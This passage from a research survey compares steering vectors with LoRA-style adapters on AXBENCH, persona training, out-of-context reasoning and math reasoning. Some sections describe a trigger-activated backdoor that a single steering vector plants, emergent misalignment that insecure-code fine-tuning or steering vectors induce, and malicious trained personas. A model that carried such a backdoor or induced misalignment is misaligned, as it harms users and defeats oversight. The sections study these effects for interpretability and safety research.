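The vector trained with the language-modelling loss improved the most. Its average score over the four Gemma-2 sites rose from 0.026 in the original benchmark to 0.65. The kind of vector and the loss were the same, and the main changes were the varied strengths and more careful tuning, so the earlier score is a poor measure of what a trained vector can do.

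The ranking of vectors and adapters also varied by model and layer. With RePS, LoRA scored higher at layer 20 of the 2B model (0.793 to 0.606), but the vector scored higher at layer 20 of the 9B model (0.892 to 0.631) and on Gemma-3-27B (1.269 to 0.982). The same method scored higher at each of these three sites with the language-modelling loss, so the reversal isn't specific to RePS. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, since the two methods were almost level at layer 31 of the 9B model. Prompting still scored higher than both on every model above 2 billion parameters.

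Wu and colleagues warn that a more exhaustive search of settings might have found better adapters for the larger models, and the scores give this some support. LoReFT can reproduce a constant vector on the prompt tokens, yet on the 27B model with RePS it scored only 0.436, against 1.269 for the vector. Acting only on the prompt may handicap LoReFT in long replies, but a gap that large could also come from training that went wrong. Even with an equal number of runs, a method may be tuned less well if it has many more parameters to fit and is more sensitive to its settings.

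Even with this doubt about LoRA, the objective made a larger difference than the type of intervention. On the Gemma-2 models, replacing BiPO with RePS raised the vector's score by 0.43 to 0.68. When both were trained with RePS, the vector's and the LoRA's scores differed by 0.01 to 0.29 across all six columns. The BiPO vectors scored about as low as the difference-of-means vectors, so training on the model's output doesn't help much if the objective or the training strength is unsuitable.

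### Extracted and trained vectors in the same places

Gröger and colleagues test more cleanly how much the source of a direction matters. On Gemma-2-2B, they added extracted directions after every layer, the same places where a shift adapter adds its trained vectors. They ran both methods and a rank-8 LoRA on the 500 AXBENCH concepts. One extracted direction, the in-context direction, is the average change in activations when four examples of the concept come before the instruction.

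| Method | Overall | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Concepts scoring above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 |
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 90 |
| In-context direction, every layer | 0.166 | 0.17 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 80 |
| Principal component, every layer | 0.160 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 1.31 | 76 |
| Shift adapter | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 |
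| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 |

The difference of means at every layer and the shift adapter both add constant vectors at the same points in the same model, but their scores differ by 0.66. The scores of the shift adapter and the LoRA differ by only 0.047 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072). For these concepts, how an experimenter finds the vectors affects the score far more than whether the intervention uses constant vectors or a LoRA.

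Replies steered with the extracted vectors were rated mostly relevant and often fluent, but they rarely contained the concept. Increasing the strength doesn't solve this, since doubling the strength of the difference of means at every layer made the text degenerate and cut the overall score from 0.207 to 0.017.

These figures aren't comparable with AXBENCH's published ones, because Gröger and colleagues used shorter replies and different instructions. They also used nearly the same strength for all concepts, which could have lowered the extracted vectors' scores. The effect was probably small, since the difference of means at layer 20 scored 0.180 here and 0.178 in the original benchmark, where every concept had its own strength.

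#### Nine behaviours in eighteen models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of extracted and trained vectors on nine behaviours in 18 models. Four of the behaviours are traits: answering in bullet points, in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic. Three are rules applied to the input, such as repeating its last word, and two are arbitrary mappings, a letter cipher and a lookup table. They trained each shift adapter on 400 instructions and scored it on 800 others. For each behaviour, they tried three extraction methods, each at one layer and at all layers, and kept the best of the six scores on the test instructions, which favours extraction.

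The average score was 0.17 for the best extracted vectors and 0.68 for the shift adapters. That gap partly reflects the choice of behaviours. On the lookup table, for example, the scores were 0.04 and 0.86, but an average of activations has no obvious way to store a table of arbitrary answers. The traits are closer to what people usually want from steering, and there the averages were 0.20 and 0.45:

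| Trait | Best extracted vector | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Pirate | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Grumpy critic | −0.06 | 0.19 |

A score of 0 corresponds to the unmodified model. For bullet points, extraction did as well as training, but it had almost no effect on the other three traits.

The measure may exaggerate the gap on traits because it is based on overlap with a reference answer. A steered model that answers in good French but in different words scores lower, while the shift adapter was trained on answers similar to the references. AXBENCH's judge doesn't compare replies with a reference, and the gap there was just as clear, so this bias can't fully explain it.

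### Personality and coherence

Extracted vectors look much better in some tests of personality. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each vector as a difference of means between five prompts that favoured the behaviour and five that opposed it. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100, and they compared steering with a prompt that told the same model whom to imitate or how to act.

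| Behaviours | Extracted vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These ratings cover only the behaviour. Bas and Novak scored coherence and relevance separately. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. AXBENCH's harmonic mean would penalise such replies heavily, which may partly explain why the same kind of vector can match prompting in one study and fall far behind it in another. Bas and Novak also used broader targets than AXBENCH, and a model may represent extraversion more consistently than a narrow topic.

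Bas and Novak suggest that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but is poor at adding the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie. Yet the prompted model scored 89.1 on public figures, so it already had enough knowledge to play them, and the vector failed to bring it out. For pirates, Gröger and colleagues found trained vectors that worked where extracted ones didn't, so steering may fail on archetypes because of the extracted direction rather than because it adds a constant vector. None of these studies tested a trained vector on Marie Curie.

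Inducing a trait may also reduce coherence more than removing one does. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B in both directions along extracted persona vectors. When the vector amplified the persona, coherence began to fall at lower steering strengths and fell more steeply than when the vector suppressed it.

A fairer way to compare methods is therefore to adjust the strength of each until its replies are equally coherent, then measure the trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for constant vectors from a difference of means, constant vectors fitted to imitate the effect of a prompt, and a fitted method whose push depends on the input. At a coherence score of 80, the average trait scores were:

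| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Fitted constant vector | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Fitted, input-dependent | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |

The two fitted rows use the same mean-squared-error loss. Fitting the vector added 32 and 38 points on the Llama models and nothing on Qwen. When the comparison used the coherence of prompted replies instead of 80, fitting raised Qwen's score from 34.8 to 50.5. Letting the push vary with the input added another 11 to 14 points on all three models. On the Llama models, how the direction was found therefore mattered more than whether the push could vary. Varying the push may matter more for character traits than for AXBENCH's concepts, because a kind or sarcastic reply depends more on what the user has written.

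Fine-tuning doesn't always beat an extracted vector either. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared prompting, difference-of-means vectors and supervised fine-tuning on emotions and personality. Prompts with a few worked examples did significantly better than the other two methods. On a personality questionnaire, adding a vector at a few middle layers came second to prompting, ahead of fine-tuning. Adding vectors at every layer did worse, so a comparison that uses every layer can make extracted vectors look less effective than they are.

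### Personas trained into adapters

Companies that build chatbots usually want a character with many traits that stay consistent over a long conversation. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona began as a *constitution*, a list of about ten first-person statements about the character.

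Maiya and colleagues trained the model in two stages, each with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. In the first, called *distillation*, a larger model answered prompts after being given the constitution, and the smaller model answered them without it. Direct preference optimisation then taught the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. In the second stage, the adapted model wrote 12,000 texts in character, reflecting on itself or talking with a copy of itself, and was then trained on them with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then merged the two adapters.

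For the steering baseline, they asked the original model to talk about anything, with and without the persona in its system prompt, and used the first principal component of the differences in activations as the steering vectors. They added these vectors in the middle three quarters of the layers. They tuned one strength by hand for each model, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

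#### Staying in character

To test robustness, Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts and added instructions to drop the persona, such as telling the model not to role-play. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from each reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The adapters scored highest on average, and the second training stage improved their score further.

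Steering has an advantage over a system prompt here because the experimenter keeps adding the vector whatever the user writes, but a prompt can sometimes override it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, and concludes that fine-tuning seems more reliable for now. Whether a prompt overrides a vector presumably depends on the vector's strength and how directly the prompt contradicts it.

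In another test, Maiya and colleagues compared adapters from different stages of training. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and an adapted model wrote the next reply. Adding the second training stage to distillation raised the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. All of these models used low-rank adapters, so the gain came from the additional training and the self-written texts.

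#### Coherence of the replies

Maiya and colleagues also had a language model choose the more coherent of two in-character replies, and kept only the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed. The adapter beat steering in 78.4% of comparisons on Llama, 94.4% on Qwen and 82.1% on Gemma. In one example, a sarcastic steered model answered a question about vaccines with a stream of capital letters and long hyphenated insults, while the adapted model made a recognisable joke. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character answers used for distillation, so it may have favoured replies in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and suggest checking the results with human raters and other judges.

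The comparison is uneven because the adapters learned from about 14 million tokens of varied conversation, while the vectors came from answers to a single prompt. The principal component was also among the weaker ways to extract a direction on AXBENCH, and all 11 personas shared one hand-picked strength. The results show that a full training pipeline produces better characters than a quickly extracted vector. They don't show how well a shift adapter would do if it trained on the same conversations, which would separate the value of the adapter from that of its training.

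Researchers can also use the two methods together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into an unsafe persona with a rank-16 LoRA. It then ran the fine-tuned model on unsafe and acceptable responses and used the difference between the mean activations as a steering vector. The adapter had already changed those activations, so the vector's success or failure would partly reflect the adapter's training.

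## Whether a trained adapter amounts to one direction

An adapter can push different inputs in different directions, but a trained一adapter may push them all in roughly the same direction. An experimenter can test this by replacing a finished fine-tune with constant vectors and measuring how much of its effect remains. The result depends on which vectors the experimenter tries.

### Out-of-context reasoning

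In *out-of-context reasoning*, a model uses facts that its training data implied but never stated. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may later be able to name the city. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues asked whether a steering vector could account for this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the city distances, on the outputs of an unnamed Python function, and on choices between risky and safe options. They tested whether it could name the city, describe the function, and say whether it was inclined towards risk.

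The adapters had rank 64 and were applied to the feed-forward blocks, either in every layer or at the output matrix of a single layer. The single-layer adapter, when placed at its best layer, did at least as well as the all-layer one. On the city and function tasks, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the test of out-of-context reasoning, probably because they overfitted the training data. The findings about single directions therefore come from the single-layer adapters, which were also the ones that generalised.

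These rank-64 adapters could have used up to 64 independent directions. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector each adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity between any two of these 40 vectors was almost always close to 1, so the adapters behaved like rank-1 adapters. This doesn't show that their strength was constant, because absolute cosine similarity ignores length and sign. It would still be 1 if an adapter pushed strongly on one token, weakly on another and in the opposite direction on a third.

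To test whether a constant vector would suffice, the researchers extracted one from each adapter in two ways. One method took the first principal component of 20 of the recorded vectors, and the other scaled each vector to length 1 and averaged them. In both cases, they set the strength to the average projection of the adapter's output onto the resulting direction. The methods differ most when the recorded vectors vary in sign. If an adapter adds (4, 0) at one token and (−2, 0) at another, the scaled vectors cancel, but the principal component still lies along the first axis.

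On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but gave more variable results and generalised worse. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks. In the city and function tasks, though, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename. They therefore chose where the constant vector applied, whereas an adapter has to learn this.

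An obvious way to get a vector without training is to subtract the average activation on "City 12345" from the average on "London". Vectors made this way did work in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with them. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had very low cosine similarity with one another.

#### A backdoor from a constant vector

A single vector also learned a fourth task that seemed to require an adapter. The model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. With the vector always added at the last token, the model did this with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up information from any trigger in the prompt. Their explanation is supported by a further test, in which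 the trigger stopped working when they restored the original attention queries at that token in every layer.

The out-of-context reasoning part of the backdoor task tested whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. Vectors and adapters both scored below the original model, so the task doesn't show that vectors can match adapters at this kind of reasoning.

### How much of the gain a constant keeps

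Gröger and colleagues tested the same idea on ordinary adapters, which modify every layer. In the same 18 models, they trained rank-8 LoRAs on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and on the nine behaviours from their steering comparison. They then applied each adapter's shared component and input-dependent part separately and measured how much of the adapter's gain each part kept. If a base model scores 60% and its adapter raises this to 80%, a part that scores 77% keeps 85% of the gain.

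| Target | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as repeating the last word | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

The shared component alone kept most of the gain in every category. This is most surprising for the transformations, because the correct output is different for every input. But the base models could already repeat a word when asked, so a constant only had to make them do it. The arbitrary mappings kept the least of their gain, which makes sense because the base models could not have known them.

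On the tasks, the percentages for the shared component and the input-dependent part add up to far more than 100%, so the two must partly duplicate each other. The shared component alone produces most of the gain, but some of the gain remains when it is removed. This overlap is possible even though the input-dependent part averages to zero.

Suppose a model scores yes-or-no questions by computing g × e, where e is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The model answers "yes" if the score is above 1, answers "no" if it is below −1, and rambles in between. If g is 0.2, every score is 0.2 or −0.2, so the model always rambles. A constant push that raises g by 2 changes the scores to 2.2 and −2.2, which makes every answer correct. Adding 2e directly to the score has the same effect, but this push averages to zero across questions if half of the correct answers are yes. An adapter that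 makes both changes can lose either one and still answer every question correctly.

The 61% is also the lowest of three estimates. Two other ways of removing the shared component kept 84% and 75% of the gain. However, the average input comes only from the last token of the prompt, so the subtraction may leave some constant push at earlier positions.

#### Parallel pushes and random adapters

The adapters also moved different inputs in similar directions. On the tasks, the change in activations after a layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the mean change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84. If a model's activations have a large mean compared with their variation, almost any matrix, trained or not, will push them in roughly the same direction.

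On the tasks, the LoRAs' shared components had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the vectors of separately trained shift adapters, compared with 0.06 for random LoRAs. The two kinds of training therefore found related but not identical directions.

The replacement for the adapter has a separate constant vector for each adapted matrix, so "one direction" is also a loose description of it. Llama-3.1-8B has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, which makes 224 vectors.

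Gröger and colleagues also found that adapters kept 83% of their gain when active only on the input tokens and 12% when active only on the answer tokens. They conclude that the update matters while the model reads the input. The test itself causes part of this difference. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the activations at the last input token, so an adapter that starts after that point can change little of a very short answer.

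#### When the base model lacks the ability

The strongest evidence that a constant depends on existing abilities comes from OLMo-2-7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters to make it answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of them, but its shared component alone, which is a constant, produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the LoRA still succeeded, and the shared component alone produced 37 to 40.

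Worked examples in a prompt seem to act differently from adapters. The examples' shared component kept less of the gain than LoRA's did, and the two components were nearly perpendicular. Adila and colleagues cite evidence that learning from such examples resembles a rank-1 weight update. These findings are compatible because the strength of a rank-1 update can vary with the input.

### Deriving a vector from an adapter's weights

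*First-Order Steering*, by Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, uses calculus to turn an adapter into a vector. Multiply the adapter by a scale s, so that each weight matrix becomes W + sΔW, and let h(x, s) be the output of a layer for input x. For small s,

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s ∂h/∂s(x, 0) + r

where the derivative is a vector and r is the remaining error. The first two terms have the same form as steering, except that the derivative depends on x. Averaging it over a sample of inputs gives a constant vector. If the layer were a single matrix, the derivative would be ΔWx, r would be zero, and the average would be the shared component ΔWμ.

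The method makes two errors. The remainder r comes from treating a curve as a straight line. By Taylor's theorem, its length is at most

(s²/2) Σ sup |∂²hᵢ/∂s²|

where the sum runs over the entries of h, and sup is the largest value between 0 and s. The other error comes from using one vector for every input. The average squared distance between the derivatives and their mean is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample, and Q is the largest rate at which the derivative can change with x. Two inputs at most L apart have derivatives at most LQ apart, and the mean squared distance from an average is half the mean squared distance between pairs.

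The second error, from using the same average change for every input, can be much larger than the first, from using the derivative. Let h(x, s) = (1 + 0.1s)²x², so the derivative at s = 0 is 0.2x². For x = 2 and s = 1, the derivative predicts a change of 0.8, and the true change is 0.84. For x = 3, it predicts 1.8, and the true change is 1.89. These errors are about 5%. But if we use the average of the two predictions, 1.3, for both inputs, it is too large by 0.46 for the first and too small by 0.59 for the second.

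Kunda and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous language. They tested the styles alone and in every combination, adding the adapters or vectors together where a test required more than one. The table shows how often classifiers found a requested style, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
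| Adapters | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| First-order vectors, all layers | 76.4 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| First-order vectors, one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition, one layer | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 |

The derived vectors beat contrastive activation addition on all three models, so an adapter can be a better source of a direction than contrasting examples. But the vectors came close to the adapters only on Qwen. They fell furthest short on analogies. With vectors at every layer, Mistral and Gemma produced analogies 0.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% and 62.3% with the adapters. An analogy has to fit the question, which may require more input-dependent changes than bullet points do. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen produced analogies 69.8% of the time with the vectors.

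The paper also introduces *HeRD-Merging*, which adds trained corrections to a combination of adapters, partly to reduce the two errors. It raised the average score of the one-layer vectors from 42.6% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement was on Qwen, with almost none on Gemma.

### Fitting constants to a tuned image generator

An experimenter can also fit constants to the tuned model's output, as Meral, Oktay and colleagues did for image and video generators in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. These models turn random noise into an image over many steps, predicting at each step how the image should change. The researchers took eight public models that others had improved by reinforcement learning, for example at rendering text or placing the right objects in a scene. They froze each original generator, added constant vectors after its layers, and trained the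 vectors, without using the reward, to make the generator's predictions match the improved model's.

The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. A result can exceed 100% because the vectors imitate the tuned model's predictions imperfectly, and the differences can happen to raise the reward. Adding the average change in activations instead recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement across the eight models.

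The averages failed for different reasons. For a reward based on human preferences, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short, and lengthening it recovered much of the missing gain. For text rendering, the average had the wrong direction, since the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to it kept 96% of their gain. Poor averages may also explain some of the weak results for first-order steering.

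Meral and colleagues fitted vectors that were the same for every prompt but differed between early and late steps, between image and text tokens, and between the generator's passes with and without the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 188 vectors with 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA the vectors replaced. The vectors also reproduced some of the LoRA's side effects. The LoRA, tuned for human preferences, had cut a measure of colour intensity to 55% of its original value, and the vectors cut it to 54%.

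Constant vectors did less well after supervised training. The researchers tested adapters that taught an image generator to draw a particular subject from a few pictures. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain for six fictional people and 73% to 95% for four other adapters. A LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors recovered more, though it had shown no detectable advantage after reinforcement learning.

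This difference fits the distinction between eliciting and teaching. Reinforcement learning rewards images that the generator can already produce at least occasionally, while information about a face it has never seen has to come from outside the generator. But the two sets of tests differed in their goals as well as their training methods, so they don't show what would happen if supervised training were used on a skill the generator already had.

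### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the training mainly strengthens a general tendency that the model already represents.

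*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation in GPT-4o. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, including one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding that feature's direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open models. Single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

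A feature direction shows that a constant vector can produce the behaviour, but the direction isn't derived directly from the adapter's effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived their vectors from the fine-tune itself. They trained a LoRA for Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and tuned models on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They added these vectors to the original model at strength 3.

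The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two sets of harmful requests. Overall, it gave such answers more often than the fine-tuned model did, and its answers contained less irrelevant code. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

These results show that the average change is enough to cause broad harm, but not that it matches the adapter. At strength 3, the added vector is three times the average change, so a higher rate than the adapter's isn't surprising. The tests measure compliance with harmful requests, while Betley and colleagues' striking examples came from ordinary questions. Cao, Lou and colleagues cite a study in which even random vectors weakened refusal, so increased compliance alone doesn't show that a vector carries the general tendency.

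#### Do different fine-tunes find the same direction?

If harmful fine-tuning strengthens an existing tendency, different datasets should lead to similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar directions in independently tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.90 between adapters trained on different subjects in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 0.11 expected by chance.

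Nadaf also looked for the tendency before any harmful training. He ran the untouched model on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave four main directions in each of four subject areas, and these overlapped far more than random directions would. Adding the resulting subspace to the untouched model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

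Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. This suggests that the model needs these directions to acquire the broad behaviour. But the intervention also stopped it from learning the narrow task, so it may have worked partly by blocking the harmful training altogether. Attempts to edit the broad behaviour out of the weights after training failed, so the trained behaviour doesn't depend on those directions in any simple way.

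Evidence from other models comes from concept-ablation fine-tuning, which removes selected directions during training but not during testing. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Casademunt and colleagues used this method to reduce misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

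Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training finds a general direction, even when a narrow one would satisfy the data, because the general solution is more stable and efficient. Models can also learn the narrow task alone.

Narrow training may make a constant shift in activations more prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the average change from narrow fine-tuning remained detectable even when the comparison also included all the changes from chat training. It attributes this to the narrow objective, which affects the activations disproportionately. The effect of fine-tuning on varied data might therefore be harder to summarise with a single vector.

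### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, names cats as its favourite animal more often. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a steering vector.

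The teacher vector is the average change in activations caused by an instruction to love cats, and the student vector is the average change caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors became more similar during training in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. Adding the student vector to the original model's activations produced the preference for cats without fine-tuning. The student lost more than half of its preference when its activation along that vector was replaced with the original model's. One direction therefore accounts for much of the learned trait, but a substantial part may lie elsewhere.

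The vector also affected transfer when the teacher wrote the data. Removing the vector from the teacher while keeping the instruction prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a teacher with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait.

If the instruction acts like a constant vector, that would help explain how numbers can transmit a preference. The vector changes the probabilities of all the teacher's outputs, including its numbers. The student starts with the same weights, so it could reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly by learning to add the same vector, and training on the numbers therefore favours that direction. In a different model, the vector for cats would affect numbers differently, which would explain why the trait usually fails to transfer between models.

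Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred better when their vectors worked better for steering. For 16 animals in Qwen, the correlation was 0.75, and the four animals that steering never brought out didn't transfer either. When teachers were steered with random vectors, students learned those vectors too, so a student can learn a vector with no recognisable meaning.

The transfer depended on how the students were trained. It failed with plain gradient descent because a few adapter parameters had such large gradients that they overwhelmed the small, consistent updates along the vector. The Adam optimiser avoided this by scaling each parameter's updates separately. The students also learned steering vectors less consistently under full fine-tuning, and traits transferred subliminally only with low-rank adapters.

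Gröger and colleagues tested whether low rank makes adapters resemble constants by training the same weight changes without a limit on rank. The shared component's portion of the energy rose from 90% to 95%, so low rank isn't what makes the push nearly constant. But on traits, the shared component alone kept only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA, so the unrestricted update's behaviour depended more on the small part that varied.

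## Raising accuracy on tasks and reasoning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* tested whether a constant vector can improve accuracy on mathematics problems, which seems unlikely because each problem needs its own calculation. The study trained shift adapters with reinforcement learning, rewarding each solution that gave the correct answer in a box. For comparison, it also trained the rank-4 adapters described earlier and, separately, all of the model's weights. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions when the training and test problems came from the same set.

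| Problems | Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Unmodified model | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | Shift adapter | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | All weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Unmodified model | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH | Shift adapter | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
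| MATH | LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| MATH | All weights | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

The constant vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain from training all the weights, falling short of full training in six of the eight cases. LoRA closed 43% to 84% of the remaining gap in five of those six cases and scored slightly below the vectors in the other, so the study's claim that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap" is too strong. LoRA may have done better in most cases because its effect varies between tokens, which is the explanation suggested in the study. But it also had more than eight times as many trainable parameters per layer as the vectors, and the study covered only a narrow range of training settings.

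Some of these gains probably come from learning to present an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.6% of the GSM8K problems in the bias-only study, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.1%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.9% and 45.6% for the same two models. Venhoff and colleagues used a different prompt, always took the most probable next token, and had a language model grade the answers, whereas the bias-only study sampled tokens at random and required the final answer in a box. Presentation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the trained vectors' 73.8% is well above 51.9%.

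### What the reward-trained vectors do

In a follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors for two models and examined how they work. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unmodified, most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
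| One vector at one layer (14 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The trained models all sampled tokens at random. Always choosing the most probable token from the unmodified model gave 36% of the full gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama. Much of the gain from training may therefore come from making the model's choices less random. A single vector at a middle layer (3,584 numbers in Qwen) recovered nearly 90% of the gain in both models.

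The vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer transforms it. In Qwen, it mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the unmodified model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. Answers that begin this way presumably tend to continue with a worked solution.

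The vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the last feed-forward step. It raised the probability of words such as "calculations" relative to "solution", which may make the model less likely to finish too early. Middle-layer vectors often worked best, but Sinii and colleagues could not determine how they worked.

Vectors trained on one model could also work in a related one. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, even though the two models share an architecture and an ancestor.

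### Seventeen tasks with labelled answers

Gröger and colleagues made a much broader comparison, on 17 tasks and 18 models. Average accuracy was 0.620 for the unmodified models, 0.746 for shift adapters and 0.745 for rank-8 LoRAs. The two methods differed by at most 0.012 on any task, and raising the LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its average by only 0.003. The researchers tuned the two methods fairly evenly, choosing the learning rate for each model and task on held-out training questions, from eight candidates for the shift adapter and six for the LoRA.

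The methods also solved mostly the same questions. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method got 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRAs trained from different random seeds agreed no more often than the two methods did.

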